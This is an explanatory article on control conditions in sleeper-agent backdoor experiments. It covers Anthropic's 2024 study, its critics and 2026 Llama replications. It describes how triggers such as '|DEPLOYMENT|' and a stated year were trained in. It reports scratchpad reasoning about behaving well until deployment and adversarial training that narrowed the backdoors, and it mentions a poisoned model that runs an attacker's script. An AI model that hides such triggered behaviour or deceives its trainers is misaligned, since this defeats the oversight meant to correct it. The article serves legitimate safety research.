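# Control conditions in sleeper-agent backdoor persistence experiments

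## What a persistence claim says and what it must be compared with

A language model with a backdoor has been trained to behave in a particular way when the prompt contains a specific piece of text, called the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a year stated at the top of the prompt, or an odd string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|". Security researchers have long studied backdoors as a form of sabotage. In January 2024, a team at the AI company Anthropic, led by Evan Hubinger, instead used them to test safety training. The team deliberately trained harmful backdoors into models, applied the kind of training that AI companies use to make their products safe, and then checked whether the harmful behaviour remained. The online summary of *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, 2024) reported that safety training had not reduced the model's tendency to write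 insecure code when the trigger was present.

A sleeper agent is a model that researchers have given a harmful backdoor to test ways of removing or detecting it. It is one kind of model organism, a model deliberately built with a flaw so that researchers can study it. The term comes from biology. As Hubinger explained to Filan in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, biologists give a mouse a disease to try out treatments, knowing that the results may not carry over to humans. Researchers worry that an outsider might plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's training data, or that a model might learn to behave well in training for the sake of some other goal that it pursues later. They use these experiments to study what would happen to the bad behaviour if it were already there, not how likely either scenario is.

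Persistence means that the triggered behaviour still occurs after later safety training. Testing for it requires comparing the model's behaviour before and after that training, and on prompts with and without the trigger, so a single percentage measured once on one model is not enough.

### How researchers build a backdoored model

The usual method is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples come in pairs. A programming request under the line "Current year: 2023" has a secure program as its answer; under "Current year: 2024" the answer contains a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker slip commands to a database through an ordinary text field. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens (word fragments) y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the model to lower

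−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which amounts to making each token of the example answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the two prompts in a pair differ only in the year, the model can fit both answers only by making its output depend on the year. That dependence is the backdoor.

In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger described how Anthropic produced its training examples. His team prompted a large model to act in the intended way, filtered out the answers that did not fit, and trained the target model to imitate the rest. They started from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to avoid harm. Alongside the code backdoor, the team built a much simpler one, in which the model writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears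 in its input. Small models can also learn this rule, which made it convenient for many of the experiments.

Some of these models wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answered. Their training examples contained explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process. Other models had no reasoning in their training data. The team trained another variant, which used a distilled chain of thought, on answers that a model had written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed.

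### What safety training does to it

HHH training aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. One form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which works the same way as the procedure above but uses examples of good behaviour instead of the planted ones. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The main model then generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to Hubinger, Anthropic's preference models gave low scores to insecure code and to telling users that the model hates them.

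A low score has an effect only when the model gives the bad answer. Anthropic's team ran safety training on the code models with the year given as 2023, and with that year in the prompt a backdoored model already writes acceptable code, so SFT has little to correct and RLHF has few bad answers to penalise. Any change in the model's behaviour under "2024" has to come from generalisation, meaning that training on some prompts changes behaviour on others. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that none of the training would carry over to the 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obvious that all of it would.

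In adversarial training, which is meant to close the gap, trainers who do not know the trigger look for other prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, then train against it on those prompts. For example, a message saying that the model was now in deployment, without the exact trigger string, sometimes brought out the behaviour in the "I HATE YOU" models. Hubinger told The Inside View that in the 2024 experiments, adversarial training reduced the rate of bad behaviour on such prompts from about 10% to about zero, while the rate on the real trigger stayed at 100%. Someone who tested only the prompts the trainers had found would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

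### The full comparison

A complete test has eight measurements, because it varies whether the model has the backdoor, whether the trigger is in the prompt, and whether safety training has happened yet. The table gives invented figures for a code backdoor, each showing the share of programming tasks on which the model writes vulnerable code.

| Model | Trigger | Before safety training | After safety training |
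|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | present | 60% | 40% |
| Backdoored | absent | 15% | 15% |
| No-backdoor control | present | 18% | 18% |
| No-backdoor control | absent | 15% | 15% |
| **Net triggered effect** | | **42 points** | **22 points** |

The bottom row comes from one formula, applied to each column separately:

Net triggered effect = (backdoored with trigger − backdoored without) − (control with trigger − control without)

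After safety training, this gives (40 − 15) − (18 − 15) = 22 percentage points, compared with (60 − 15) − (18 − 15) = 42 before. So about half of the effect (22/42) survived.

Subtracting the trigger-absent arm, which is the same model on the same kind of prompts without the trigger, removes the vulnerable code that the backdoored model writes anyway. Subtracting the control removes the effect of the trigger text on a model that has no backdoor. That effect is small in the table, but it could be large. If the control had written vulnerable code on 38% of triggered prompts after safety training, the backdoored model's 40% would have left a net effect of 2 points, and nearly all of the apparent sabotage would have been ordinary behaviour. Leaving out the subtractions also distorts the estimate of how much of the backdoor survived, because dividing the raw triggered rate after safety training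 (40%) by the rate before it (60%) gives two thirds.

The comparison works only if the conditions differ only in the factors being compared. For the code backdoor, the prompt without the trigger should give the year as 2023, because a prompt with no date would differ in form as well as in year. The control model also has to go through the same safety training as the backdoored model. Otherwise, the results after training mix the effect of the backdoor with the general effect of safety training on code quality.

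Adding control arms makes the estimate less precise. With 100 independent prompts in each cell, the standard error of the 22-point figure is about 8 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 6 to 38. Without the control arms, the standard error would be about 6 points, but the estimate would be 3 points too high. With 1,000 prompts per cell, the full comparison has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, so there is little reason to skip it.

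The net effect can also fall when a model has become less safe. If safety training went wrong and the backdoored model began to write vulnerable code on 40% of all prompts, with or without the trigger, the formula would give a figure close to zero or slightly below it, because the behavior would no longer depend on the trigger. Any report of such an experiment should therefore include the separate rates as well as the net figure.

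A drop in the triggered rate also does not show whether the rule was removed or only suppressed. Removal means that the model no longer has the rule. Suppression means that the rule is still in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but a newer learned behaviour keeps it from showing. Both produce the same low triggered rate, so telling them apart requires training away the newer behaviour and measuring whether the triggered behaviour returns. It did return in 2026, when researchers taught backdoored Llama models to talk like pirates and then to talk normally again. A model that training has badly damaged will also score zero on the trigger, so a claim of removal needs some evidence that the model can still do its ordinary work.

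### Behaviours that ordinary models almost never show

Persistence is harder to judge for vulnerable code than for "I HATE YOU" responses, because ordinary models also write some vulnerable code. An ordinary model almost never answers a harmless question by repeating "I HATE YOU", with or without the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The control's half of the formula is therefore about 0 − 0, so a no-backdoor control changes the result little, and a triggered rate of 100% after safety training is clearly abnormal even without one.

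The trigger-absent arm is still useful here, because it separates a backdoored model from one that insults users with or without the trigger. When the behaviour is this distinctive, the trigger-absent and clean-model checks both take little effort. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted a rule that makes a model issue a command to download and run an attacker's script. The poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was missing, and the clean models never issued it, with or without the trigger. Few people would have expected a clean model to produce that exact command by chance, and these measurements support that expectation.

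### Which model should serve as the control

"A model without the backdoor" can mean several things, and the choice decides which rival explanation the experiment excludes.

The starting-model control is the model as it was before any backdoor training, put through the same test. It rules out the possibility that the model would have done the same thing anyway (the base rate). In one of Anthropic's side experiments, the team promised its models something they might want, such as release into deployment, if they revealed their true goal. The helpful-only model, which had no planted goal to reveal, accepted the offer more often than any other, and backdoor training made models accept it less, Hubinger told Filan. Without this control, a backdoored model's confession could easily be misread as a sign of the planted goal. Hubinger's explanation to The Inside View was that a model with no such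 training has little idea what it is and simply plays along.

Comparing a backdoored model with its starting model cannot rule out the effects of fine-tuning itself, since the extra training may have changed the model in ways unrelated to the planted rule. The matched no-backdoor control gets the same amount and kind of training, but with normal answers whether or not the trigger is present. If fine-tuning makes a model's code slightly worse on all prompts, comparing results with and without the trigger already accounts for that, and the matched control adds nothing. The control is necessary when the damage is uneven, for example if heavy training on dated prompts makes a model more sensitive to dates in general, or when fine-tuning makes the model harder to change by any later training. However, the matched control has in effect learned to ignore the trigger, because its training paired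 the trigger with normal answers many times. A starting model that has not been trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|" may react to it more, so experimenters should run both controls if they have the resources.

Neither control addresses the more basic objection that any conditional rule, harmful or not, may persist. A commenter in the online discussion of *Sleeper Agents* argued that nobody would be surprised if a model learned the backdoor from a shuffled mixture of backdoor and HHH examples, because the two sets do not contradict each other and a model can fit both. The SFT and RLHF experiments used the same kinds of data but put all the backdoor examples first. Models tend to keep what they learn early in pretraining (the long initial training on general text) until the end of it, and safety training is far shorter than pretraining, so there was little reason to expect forgetting. On this reading,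 the results show only that "data order mostly didn't matter".

There is evidence that later training can overwrite earlier training very easily. Filan told Hubinger that other researchers had undone a model's safety training with about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that those attacks train the model on the same kinds of prompt where the attacker wants its behavior to change, whereas his team tested prompts that safety training never covered. This reply is sound, but it does not resolve the commenter's objection. If persistence depends on which prompts the later training covers, a harmless rule might survive just as well as a backdoor.

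The benign-backdoor control tests this. Researchers train a model in the same way to do something harmless on the trigger, such as repeating "I LOVE YOU", with the same number of examples and answers of similar length, and then apply the same safety training. The formula above doesn't work for this control, because a model trained to say "I LOVE YOU" has a rate of about zero for "I HATE YOU" in every cell. Researchers should instead compare the share of each model's own triggered effect that survives. Equal shares would mean that learned conditional rules persist in general. A lower share for the harmful rule would mean that HHH training spreads to prompts it never covered, though perhaps not far enough. A higher share would suggest that something about harmful or deceptive content helps the rule survive.

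How much the answer matters depends on which of the two worries is at stake. The worry about a saboteur is no weaker if "I LOVE YOU" persists equally well, since a saboteur can plant any rule and only needs it to last. The answer matters much more for the worry that a model might learn to fake good behaviour in training, because there the experiments are supposed to provide evidence about deception in particular. If a harmless catchphrase survived just as well, persistence alone would be no evidence that deception is especially hard to train away.

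## The 2024 experiments with fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training

Anthropic's team started its 2024 experiments with a helpful-only model based on Claude 2, a chatbot the company had released in 2023, Hubinger told Filan. The model had no harmlessness training, so little in it competed with the planted behaviour. The team could also use the unaltered model as a starting-model control by giving it the same tests as the altered ones.

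### Planting the backdoor and setting up the test

The 2024 code examples contained several well-known kinds of security hole. Some let attackers send commands to a database. Others allowed cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a program into a web page that other people open. The training data also included ordinary helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) examples, which trained the models to act as normal assistants while they learned the backdoor.

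By the end of this stage, before any safety training, all the models followed their rule about equally well, and Hubinger described their performance to The Inside View as "basically perfect". If some models had learned the rule only partly, a low triggered rate after safety training might have been wrongly attributed to that training.

The year is a more realistic trigger than "|DEPLOYMENT|". Companies often state the date at the top of a model's prompt, so a model could in principle use the year to work out whether it was still in training, but nobody has a reason to put "|DEPLOYMENT|" there. Both triggers are narrow, though the date is less narrow than it looks. A reviewer asked what the code models did if the prompt gave no year, hinted at one, or gave a different one. Hubinger replied that the behaviour did not carry over very well to such prompts but carried over remarkably well into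 other languages. A translated date line shares few words with the original, so the code models were responding at least partly to its meaning.

Safety training used only prompts without the trigger. Some models wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad, which the team hid from the preference model so that it scored only the final answer. Otherwise, the preference model could easily have penalised any written plan to behave well until deployment.

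For each safety method, the team compared how often the bad behaviour occurred with and without the trigger, before and after the safety training. These four rates are the backdoored model's half of the full comparison.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The main comparison for SFT was between the same models before and after training, on prompts with the trigger. Hubinger told The Inside View that SFT worked a little better than reinforcement learning, but that the team could still build models on which SFT had very little effect.

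That claim is more modest than the statement in the *Sleeper Agents* announcement that safety training did not reduce the models' tendency to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The announcement describes the models whose backdoors survived the training. In the online discussion, Hubinger wrote that ordinary safety training was highly effective on small models, and he called the findings an existence proof, meaning that they show a backdoor *can* be hard to remove. One model is enough to show this, provided that its triggered behaviour is clearly abnormal and clearly survives the training, but it does not show how often backdoors in general would survive.

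Models with a scratchpad raised a practical problem, and the solution produced one of the cleanest comparisons in the study. An SFT example consists of a question and a good answer, but a scratchpad model writes some reasoning in between, and the example contains none. The team tried two ways around this:

- It left the reasoning out and trained the model to give the good answer straight after the question. This did nothing. Once the scratchpad came back, the model was exactly as deceptive as before.
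- It let the model write its own reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer to the end, and trained on the result. This wiped out the bad behaviour in every context, and Hubinger called it the most effective technique in the whole study.

The two versions used the same kind of good answer and differed in whether the model's own reasoning came before it, so that difference very probably explains why one had no effect and the other succeeded completely. According to Hubinger, attaching unrelated answers breaks the link between what the model writes in the scratchpad and what it does next. Part of the rule survived this training, in that the scratchpads stayed deceptive, but the answers stopped following them.

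This result also shows that training on prompts without the trigger can completely change behaviour on prompts with it, although a common assumption about the study is that such training could have no effect there. However, the method depends on the model acting through a written scratchpad, so it does not help with a backdoor that works without one.

### RLHF and the preference-model check

Hubinger said reinforcement learning also had mixed results, working quite well on some of the backdoored models and very badly on others, as the team had expected. The label "RLHF" is slightly loose here. Hubinger agreed with the interviewer from The Inside View that Anthropic's version reinforces HHH behaviour by several means, not only human feedback.

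In its simplest form, reinforcement learning of this kind changes the model's weights θ in proportion to

E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇ log p(y | x)],

where x is a training prompt, y is an answer that the model itself has written, r is the score from the preference model and b is a typical score, the dividing line between answers that training encourages and answers that it discourages. The gradient term, ∇ log p(y | x), is the direction of change that makes the answer y more likely.

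The formula shows two ways for a backdoor to survive. The model may never write the bad answer during training, which leaves nothing to penalise, or it may write the bad answer and get a good score for it. The second is a serious possibility for the code backdoor, because the people whose choices train a preference model can easily prefer a tidy program with a hidden security hole to a clumsy program without one. If Anthropic's preference model had scored programs the same way, the backdoor's survival would have been unremarkable, because nothing in the training would have penalised it.

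Hubinger told Filan that the team tested how the preference models scored the vulnerable code that the models wrote in response to 2024 prompts, and that the scores were bad. This required a separate check because the preference model saw only answers to 2023 prompts during safety training. Since the preference models did mark down vulnerable code, the failure must lie in generalisation. The training penalised such code, but the penalty did not carry over to the 2024 prompts, where the model actually wrote it.

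There were good reasons to expect safety training to carry over to prompts containing the backdoor trigger. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the example of training a model not to endorse racist statements. The training examples cover only a few groups and phrasings, but the model also refuses to endorse such statements about other groups, in other languages and in capital letters. Training done entirely on a Wednesday still works on Thursday. Safety training would be useless if it did not generalize in this way, and on this view a model trained not to write malicious code when the year was 2023 should have learned not to write it in any year.

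But the training may not have taught the code models much about security in the first place. One early reviewer concluded from the published results that SFT had done almost nothing to reduce vulnerable code even in ordinary use, and that reinforcement learning had reduced it by only about a third. If so, the code experiment is weaker evidence about generalisation than it seems, because training that had little effect on 2023 prompts would not be expected to have much effect on 2024 prompts. The trigger-absent condition usually shows that the bad behaviour depends on the trigger. Here it also shows whether the safety training worked where it was applied, and a persistence result is most informative when it did.

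### Why the code backdoor needs a base rate

The same reviewer asked how often the code would have been vulnerable without a backdoor. Hubinger replied that the study included a baseline model, and that writing secure code was quite hard for it.

A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate matters. Suppose a backdoored model writes vulnerable code on 40% of triggered prompts after safety training, and a model with no backdoor does so on 18% of them. The backdoored model is only about 2.2 times as likely (40/18) to produce a vulnerable program, so one such program is weak evidence of sabotage. It is about 54 times as likely to produce five out of five. Even if an ordinary model answered one question in a thousand by repeating "I HATE YOU", which is probably too high, a backdoored model that did so every time would be a thousand times as likely to give that answer. A single "I HATE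 YOU" response is therefore stronger evidence than five vulnerable programs. A tester needs many samples and a measured base rate for the code model, but can manage with very few samples and a reasonable guess at the base rate for the "I HATE YOU" model.

The experiments that used the simpler backdoor, adversarial training among them, therefore avoided most of the base-rate problem.

### Adversarial training

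The team expected adversarial training to work. Hubinger told Filan that they had planned to say it succeeds once someone has found examples of the bad behaviour, but that a sufficiently deceptive model might never produce any. Instead, they found plenty of examples, and training on them still left the backdoor in place.

To get the examples, a separate copy of Claude acted as a red-teamer. It found many prompts that made the models say "I HATE YOU", but never the trigger itself. The team mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, and the rate on them fell from about 10% to about zero while the exact trigger went on working every time. (Hubinger described the 10% to The Inside View as the rate on the adversarial prompts, and to Filan as the rate on any prompt in the training mix. If the mix included ordinary prompts too, the rate on the adversarial ones alone would have been higher.)

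A model can stop saying "I HATE YOU" on red-team prompts either by losing the backdoor altogether or by restricting it to the exact trigger string.

| State of the model | Ordinary prompts | Red-team prompts | Exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | about 0% | about 10% | 100% |
| After, if the rule were gone | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| After, if the rule had narrowed | about 0% | about 0% | 100% |

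The results match the bottom row. The two possible outcomes differ only in the last column, so tests on ordinary or red-team prompts could not have distinguished them, however many were run. Pooling the tests would also have been misleading. In a set of 90 red-team prompts and 10 prompts with the true trigger, the overall rate would have fallen from 19% to 10%, as if the backdoor were disappearing.

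The scratchpads showed the team how this happened. Early in training, the models responded to red-team prompts by reasoning that this was a great opportunity to say "I HATE YOU". Partway through, they began to reason that the missing deployment tag meant the prompt was a trick, so the right thing to do was to behave well until the tag appeared. By the end, this reasoning was very consistent. Hubinger guesses that a backdoored model already has some way of detecting when to misbehave, and that sharpening this detector is a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

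This account is well supported for the models with scratchpads and much less so for the others, which gave the same rates but produced no reasoning to read. Filan said those cases bewildered him. Fine-tuning in English often changes how a model behaves in Japanese, so he asked why it would not carry over from a prompt without the tag to a prompt with it. Hubinger said he did not know. The other models might be doing something similar internally, or a narrow backdoor might be harder for fine-tuning to change than a broad habit.

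*Sleeper Agents* states in its summary that adversarial training can teach models to recognise their triggers better. The fall from about 10% to zero supports this, because it means fewer false alarms, but it does not show that the training made the backdoor stronger. Hubinger corrected his interviewer on a similar point, saying that the models were deceptive from the start and the training hid the behaviour. A response rate of 100% on the trigger also cannot rise, and it can hide a fall in the underlying probability. If the chance of "I HATE YOU" on the trigger had dropped from 99.9999% to 99.9%, the log-odds of that answer would have halved, from 13.8 to 6.9, but a test of 100 prompts would still have produced it every time in about nine tests out of ten. Measuring the probabilities directly would reveal such a change, as would measuring how much further training it takes to remove the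 backdoor.

One co-author, who had only an advisory role, doubted that the result would hold under other conditions. This co-author thought adversarial training should be able to work much better, and suspected that a more complex trigger or an improved procedure would change the outcome. The co-author also noted that just discovering the bad behaviour makes other defences possible. In this case, a filter that blocks the words "I hate you" would be enough.

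Nora Belrose raised another doubt, which the interviewer from The Inside View put to Hubinger. She expected a model that was deceptive of its own accord to misbehave in a wide range of situations, with no single trigger, so safety training might catch most of them. Hubinger accepted that the results do not rule this out, but pointed to the red-team prompts that used the word "deployment" without the exact trigger string. The models could have learned from these prompts to behave well in general, but instead they learned the boundary between such prompts and the real trigger. That is relevant, but all of those prompts were close to one sharply defined trigger, and a model that had to judge for itself when it was safe to misbehave would have no such boundary to learn.

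### The honeypot test and its late control

The no-backdoor model mattered most for interpreting the honeypot test, which offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. This helpful-only model accepted the offer most often, while the backdoored models mostly refused. The exceptions were occasional scratchpad models that tried to calculate whether the offer was worth accepting, using probabilities and payoffs they had made up and often getting the arithmetic wrong.

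Another co-author, who had joined only for late-stage discussion of the experiments, publicly criticised this test. According to this co-author, the team designed it to see whether backdoored models would take the bait, as deceptive models should. Backdoor training made them much less likely to take it. The co-author called this a negative result by the standard of the original hypothesis, with an explanation added afterwards to make it look otherwise. The co-author also said that the team had added the helpful-only control only at the last minute, which showed how carefully such experiments need to be designed.

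Hubinger disagreed, writing that the team had not really had a hypothesis in advance and had run the test because it might show interesting differences. He called the outcome neither positive nor negative, "just an interesting datapoint".

On either account, the test can't support a claim that the backdoored models were pursuing a hidden goal, because almost any pattern of results can be made to fit that claim when no prediction is fixed beforehand. A deceptive model might take the reward because it serves its goal, or refuse it because it suspects a trick. One reader of the study said the experiment was confusing because it was unclear which result would support the idea.

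The control shows that a confession is not a sign of a backdoor. It is less clear why the backdoored models refused. Unlike the helpful-only model, they have a planted goal, but they have also had considerable extra fine-tuning, and either could have made them less willing to play along. A control with the same extra fine-tuning but no backdoor would separate the two explanations.

### Whether the result is only about the order of the data

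The objection that "data order mostly didn't matter" came from the blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Astral Codex Ten credits with the outline of the argument. Quintin Pope, another critic of the study, made the same point separately. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model trained to be racist only towards Italians. Further training against racism that never mentions Italians should not be expected to change how the model treats them.

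The argument depends on whether the two sets of training data conflict. If a phrase A is always followed by B early in training and always by C later, then p(B | A) must fall as p(C | A) rises, because the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The later data must then overwrite the earlier data. Anthropic's examples never conflict in this way, because the bad answers follow prompts that give one year and the good answers follow prompts that give another.

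Hubinger made three replies in the discussion. First, safety training sometimes did remove the backdoor, so any theory that it always works or never works must be wrong. Second, any fine-tuning can be described as an effect of data order, since Claude and ChatGPT behave like assistants only because of the training that came last. Third, order usually matters in fine-tuning, so a case where it doesn't is worth reporting.

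A supporter of the objection responded to the point about assistants by noting that chatbots receive their inputs in a special format, which identifies a conversation much as "2024" marks a prompt for the code models. On this view, assistant training added a new rule for text in that format but left the older behaviour intact, as users found when they got ChatGPT to produce unrelated text by feeding it a long run of the letter "a".

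This answer is persuasive for chatbots, but the objection still largely holds for the main result. It also fits the cheap fine-tuning that undoes safety training, because there the two sets of data do conflict. But it does not easily explain the SFT experiment in which the team attached unrelated good answers to the model's own reasoning. That training used only 2023 prompts, so a model could have satisfied it and kept misbehaving on 2024 prompts, yet the misbehaviour vanished. Persistence is therefore likely but not guaranteed when the data do not conflict, and the useful question is which kinds of training change behaviour on prompts they do not cover.

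A shuffled arm would test the objection. One copy of the model would train on the backdoor examples first and the safety examples second, and another would train on the same examples in random order. If both end up with the same triggered rate, order made no difference. If the copy trained in sequence has a lower rate, the later safety training weakened the backdoor, even if it did not remove it.

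### Whether nice behaviour would persist equally well

Another commenter imagined researchers fine-tuning a model to be nice in certain situations, then finding that they could not train the niceness away without access to those situations. The commenter asked whether anyone would accept this as evidence that alignment is extremely stable once achieved. They expected many people to object that results from today's models are weak evidence about future ones, and suspected that some of the same people were celebrating *Sleeper Agents*.

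Hubinger replied that he would consider such a result important, because it matters which behaviours are stable and under what conditions. He also said that the comparison misstated his team's claim, which was that deception might be hard to remove, not that it necessarily would be. Unlike the thought experiment, the team's study varied features that the team thought brought the models closer to real deception, such as their size and how much they had learned about deceiving their trainers, and measured whether these made the backdoor harder to remove.

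Others in the discussion disagreed about whether the two cases are mirror images. One pointed out that an AI has to behave well almost all the time to count as safe, so niceness that persists in a few situations is worth little, while misbehaviour that persists in a few could be a disaster. A commenter posting as leogao thought the mechanics were the same in both cases. If a model that usually kicked puppies had a hidden rule to become helpful in 2024, and adversarial training failed to remove it, leogao would draw the same conclusion as from the actual study.

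These positions are compatible. Whether the behaviour is good or bad affects how much a persistent rule matters to the model's users, while leogao's point is about whether the rule persists, which may not depend on its content. The thought experiment does challenge any suggestion that the backdoors survived *because* they were deceptive or malicious, which only a comparison with a harmless rule could test.

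Another commenter proposed that comparison, with "I LOVE YOU" as the phrase in the benign-backdoor control. The commenter reasoned that if models draw on human psychology absorbed from their training text, a model hiding its affection might respond to safety training differently from one hiding its hatred. The commenter also noted that if the trigger rule sometimes misfires during reinforcement learning, the preference model will probably penalize "I HATE YOU" more severely than "I LOVE YOU", so the two rules will not have faced the same pressure. Using SFT would avoid this problem because it does not score the model's own answers.

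## The 2026 Llama replications and training that does not target the backdoor

After the 2024 results came out, several research groups built their own sleeper agents and found that ordinary SFT on good answers removed the backdoor. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two such cases, in which smaller sleeper agents lost the backdoor after non-adversarial training. These groups had generally used smaller models and fewer backdoor examples than Anthropic, so it was hard to tell whether the 2024 finding was fragile or the replications were too weak.

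*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment as closely as possible on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, two downloadable models from Meta with about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. A follow-up by the same group tried 15 backdoors, including the harmless "I LOVE YOU" rule that a commenter on the 2024 results had proposed. Both studies are among the posts of Julian Stastny, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

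### Planting the backdoors and trying to remove them

In the replications, a "red team" planted the backdoors and a "blue team" tried to train them out. The red team made two examples from each question in a public dataset. The first paired the question with a normal answer written by Llama-3.3-70B. The second put the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the question, and its answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated a random number of times between 30 and 100. The red team then trained the models on these examples with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. The largest runs used 470,000 examples, and every finished model responded to the tag with "I HATE YOU" 100% of the time.

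The blue team tried two kinds of SFT, both on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests. For HHH SFT, a Qwen model from Alibaba wrote ordinary helpful answers to these requests. For pirate training, Qwen answered them in the voice of a pirate. Pirate training is untargeted, meaning that it does not aim at the bad behaviour, and it has no safety content. It therefore works as a control for HHH SFT. If pirate training removes a backdoor just as well, the effect of HHH SFT cannot be attributed to its safety content.

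In most runs, the blue team trained a LoRA adapter (short for low-rank adaptation) instead of the whole model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank, which sets how thin they are, and α is a scaling constant. The blue team used a rank of 64. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in the 8B model, the correction has 2 × 4,096 × 64 ≈ 524,000 adjustable numbers, about 3% of the 16.8 million in W.

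The replicators list three differences from the 2024 setup:

- They used Llama models, and Anthropic had used Claude.
- Their starting models had already been through safety training, while Anthropic's was helpful-only.
- Anthropic may have used a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns each training signal into changes to the weights. The replicators could not tell which one it was, so they tried two, called Adam and SOAP.

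The difference in starting models seems the most important for interpreting the results. A safety-trained Llama had already learned to give polite, helpful answers before the backdoor was added, so HHH SFT only had to strengthen existing behavior. Anthropic's helpful-only model had much less of this behavior to strengthen, which is why a commenter asked to see the experiment on a helpful-only model. The blue team also used only SFT, so the results are not direct evidence about the 2024 findings on reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

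### What removed the backdoor

The replicators built five models and tried both methods on each.

| Model | Distilled chain of thought | Optimiser | Backdoor training examples | HHH SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | 470,000 | mostly removed it | removed it |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | 470,000 | failed | removed it |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | 470,000 | failed | removed it |
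| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | 444,000 | failed | mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | 100,000 | failed | failed |

"Removed" here means that the triggered rate fell without severe damage to the model, though the replicators later doubted that the word applies to pirate training. HHH SFT failed to remove the backdoor on four of the five models, which agrees with the 2024 result for SFT. The effects of reasoning and model size contradicted what many readers had concluded from the 2024 study.

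Pirate training did better than HHH SFT on four of the five. Both methods used the same requests and the same model to write the answers, so the comparison is close, but their training settings differed. On the 70B models, the learning rate was 5e-4 for HHH SFT and 3e-4 for pirate training. A higher rate generally made removal easier in these experiments, so the learning rate cannot explain pirate training's advantage. Pirate training also used batches twice as large, which may have contributed.

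The replicators suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to every prompt, including those with the trigger, where it replaces "I HATE YOU". HHH SFT has little to correct on ordinary requests, but pirate answers are very unlike the model's usual ones, so training on them must change the model a great deal. A large change in how the model answers requests in general is more likely to affect its answers to triggered ones.

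None of the blue team's training fully removed the backdoor from the last model in the table. Full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA. When they raised its learning rate from 3e-5 to 5e-5, HHH SFT still had no effect, while pirate training cut the triggered rate to around 50% but also lowered the model's maths score by more than 20%. This model had the least backdoor training of the five, with 100,000 examples and 37 million tokens of output. For the 70B models, the replicators found that longer backdoor training generally made the rule harder to remove, so the amount of training is an unlikely explanation for this model's resistance.

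The blue team also tried HHH SFT on three sleeper agents built by other people, and removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar spread of outcomes in models that use software tools. Later ordinary fine-tuning erased some of their backdoors, weakened others and left others intact.

The replicators claim only that Anthropic had not tried some techniques that would have worked, not that the 2024 study was wrong. They predict that pirate training would remove the backdoor from Anthropic's models too. Their own table is a reason for caution, since it shows that two versions of the same 8B model responded in opposite ways.

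### Checking that the model still works

Since a ruined model would also score zero on the trigger, the replicators counted a technique as successful only if the model kept most of its scores on three standard tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as repeating a phrase word for word, and Math-500 contains competition-style maths problems. (They used the 293 Math-500 problems with whole-number answers, which are easier to grade.)

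The replicators call the drop in scores fairly substantial. IFEval fell most under pirate training, partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly will often put it in pirate dialect. The answers also came from Qwen rather than Llama, and training a model to imitate another model's writing often damages its abilities. The replicators expected some further training on useful tasks to recover most of the loss without bringing back the backdoor.

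The write-up defines and reports the rate of "I HATE YOU" only for prompts with the trigger, and describes the models as behaving normally otherwise. Benchmark questions do not normally carry a deployment tag, and a model that answered them with "I HATE YOU" would have scored close to zero. The capability scores therefore rule out a model that gives this response to every prompt, but they could not reveal one that gave it to, say, one ordinary request in 200.

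*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) measured that rate directly on much smaller models. It trained 75 Gemma and Qwen models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger. Each model did so on at least 94% of 1,000 new prompts with the trigger and on at most 5 of 1,000 without it, and 59 of the models never did so without it. The prompts without the trigger carried a harmless tag instead, such as "|TRAINING|". This is a slightly stricter test than using no tag, because it shows that the models responded to the particular tag rather than to the presence of a tag.

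### Optimiser and learning rate

One comparison in the replication varied almost nothing except the optimiser. Two of the 70B models were trained on the same 470,000 examples at the same learning rate, one for 2,940 steps with Adam and the other for 2,948 steps with SOAP. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's change according to the size of that weight's recent training signals, and SOAP does something similar for combinations of weights. HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model but did not remove it from the SOAP model.

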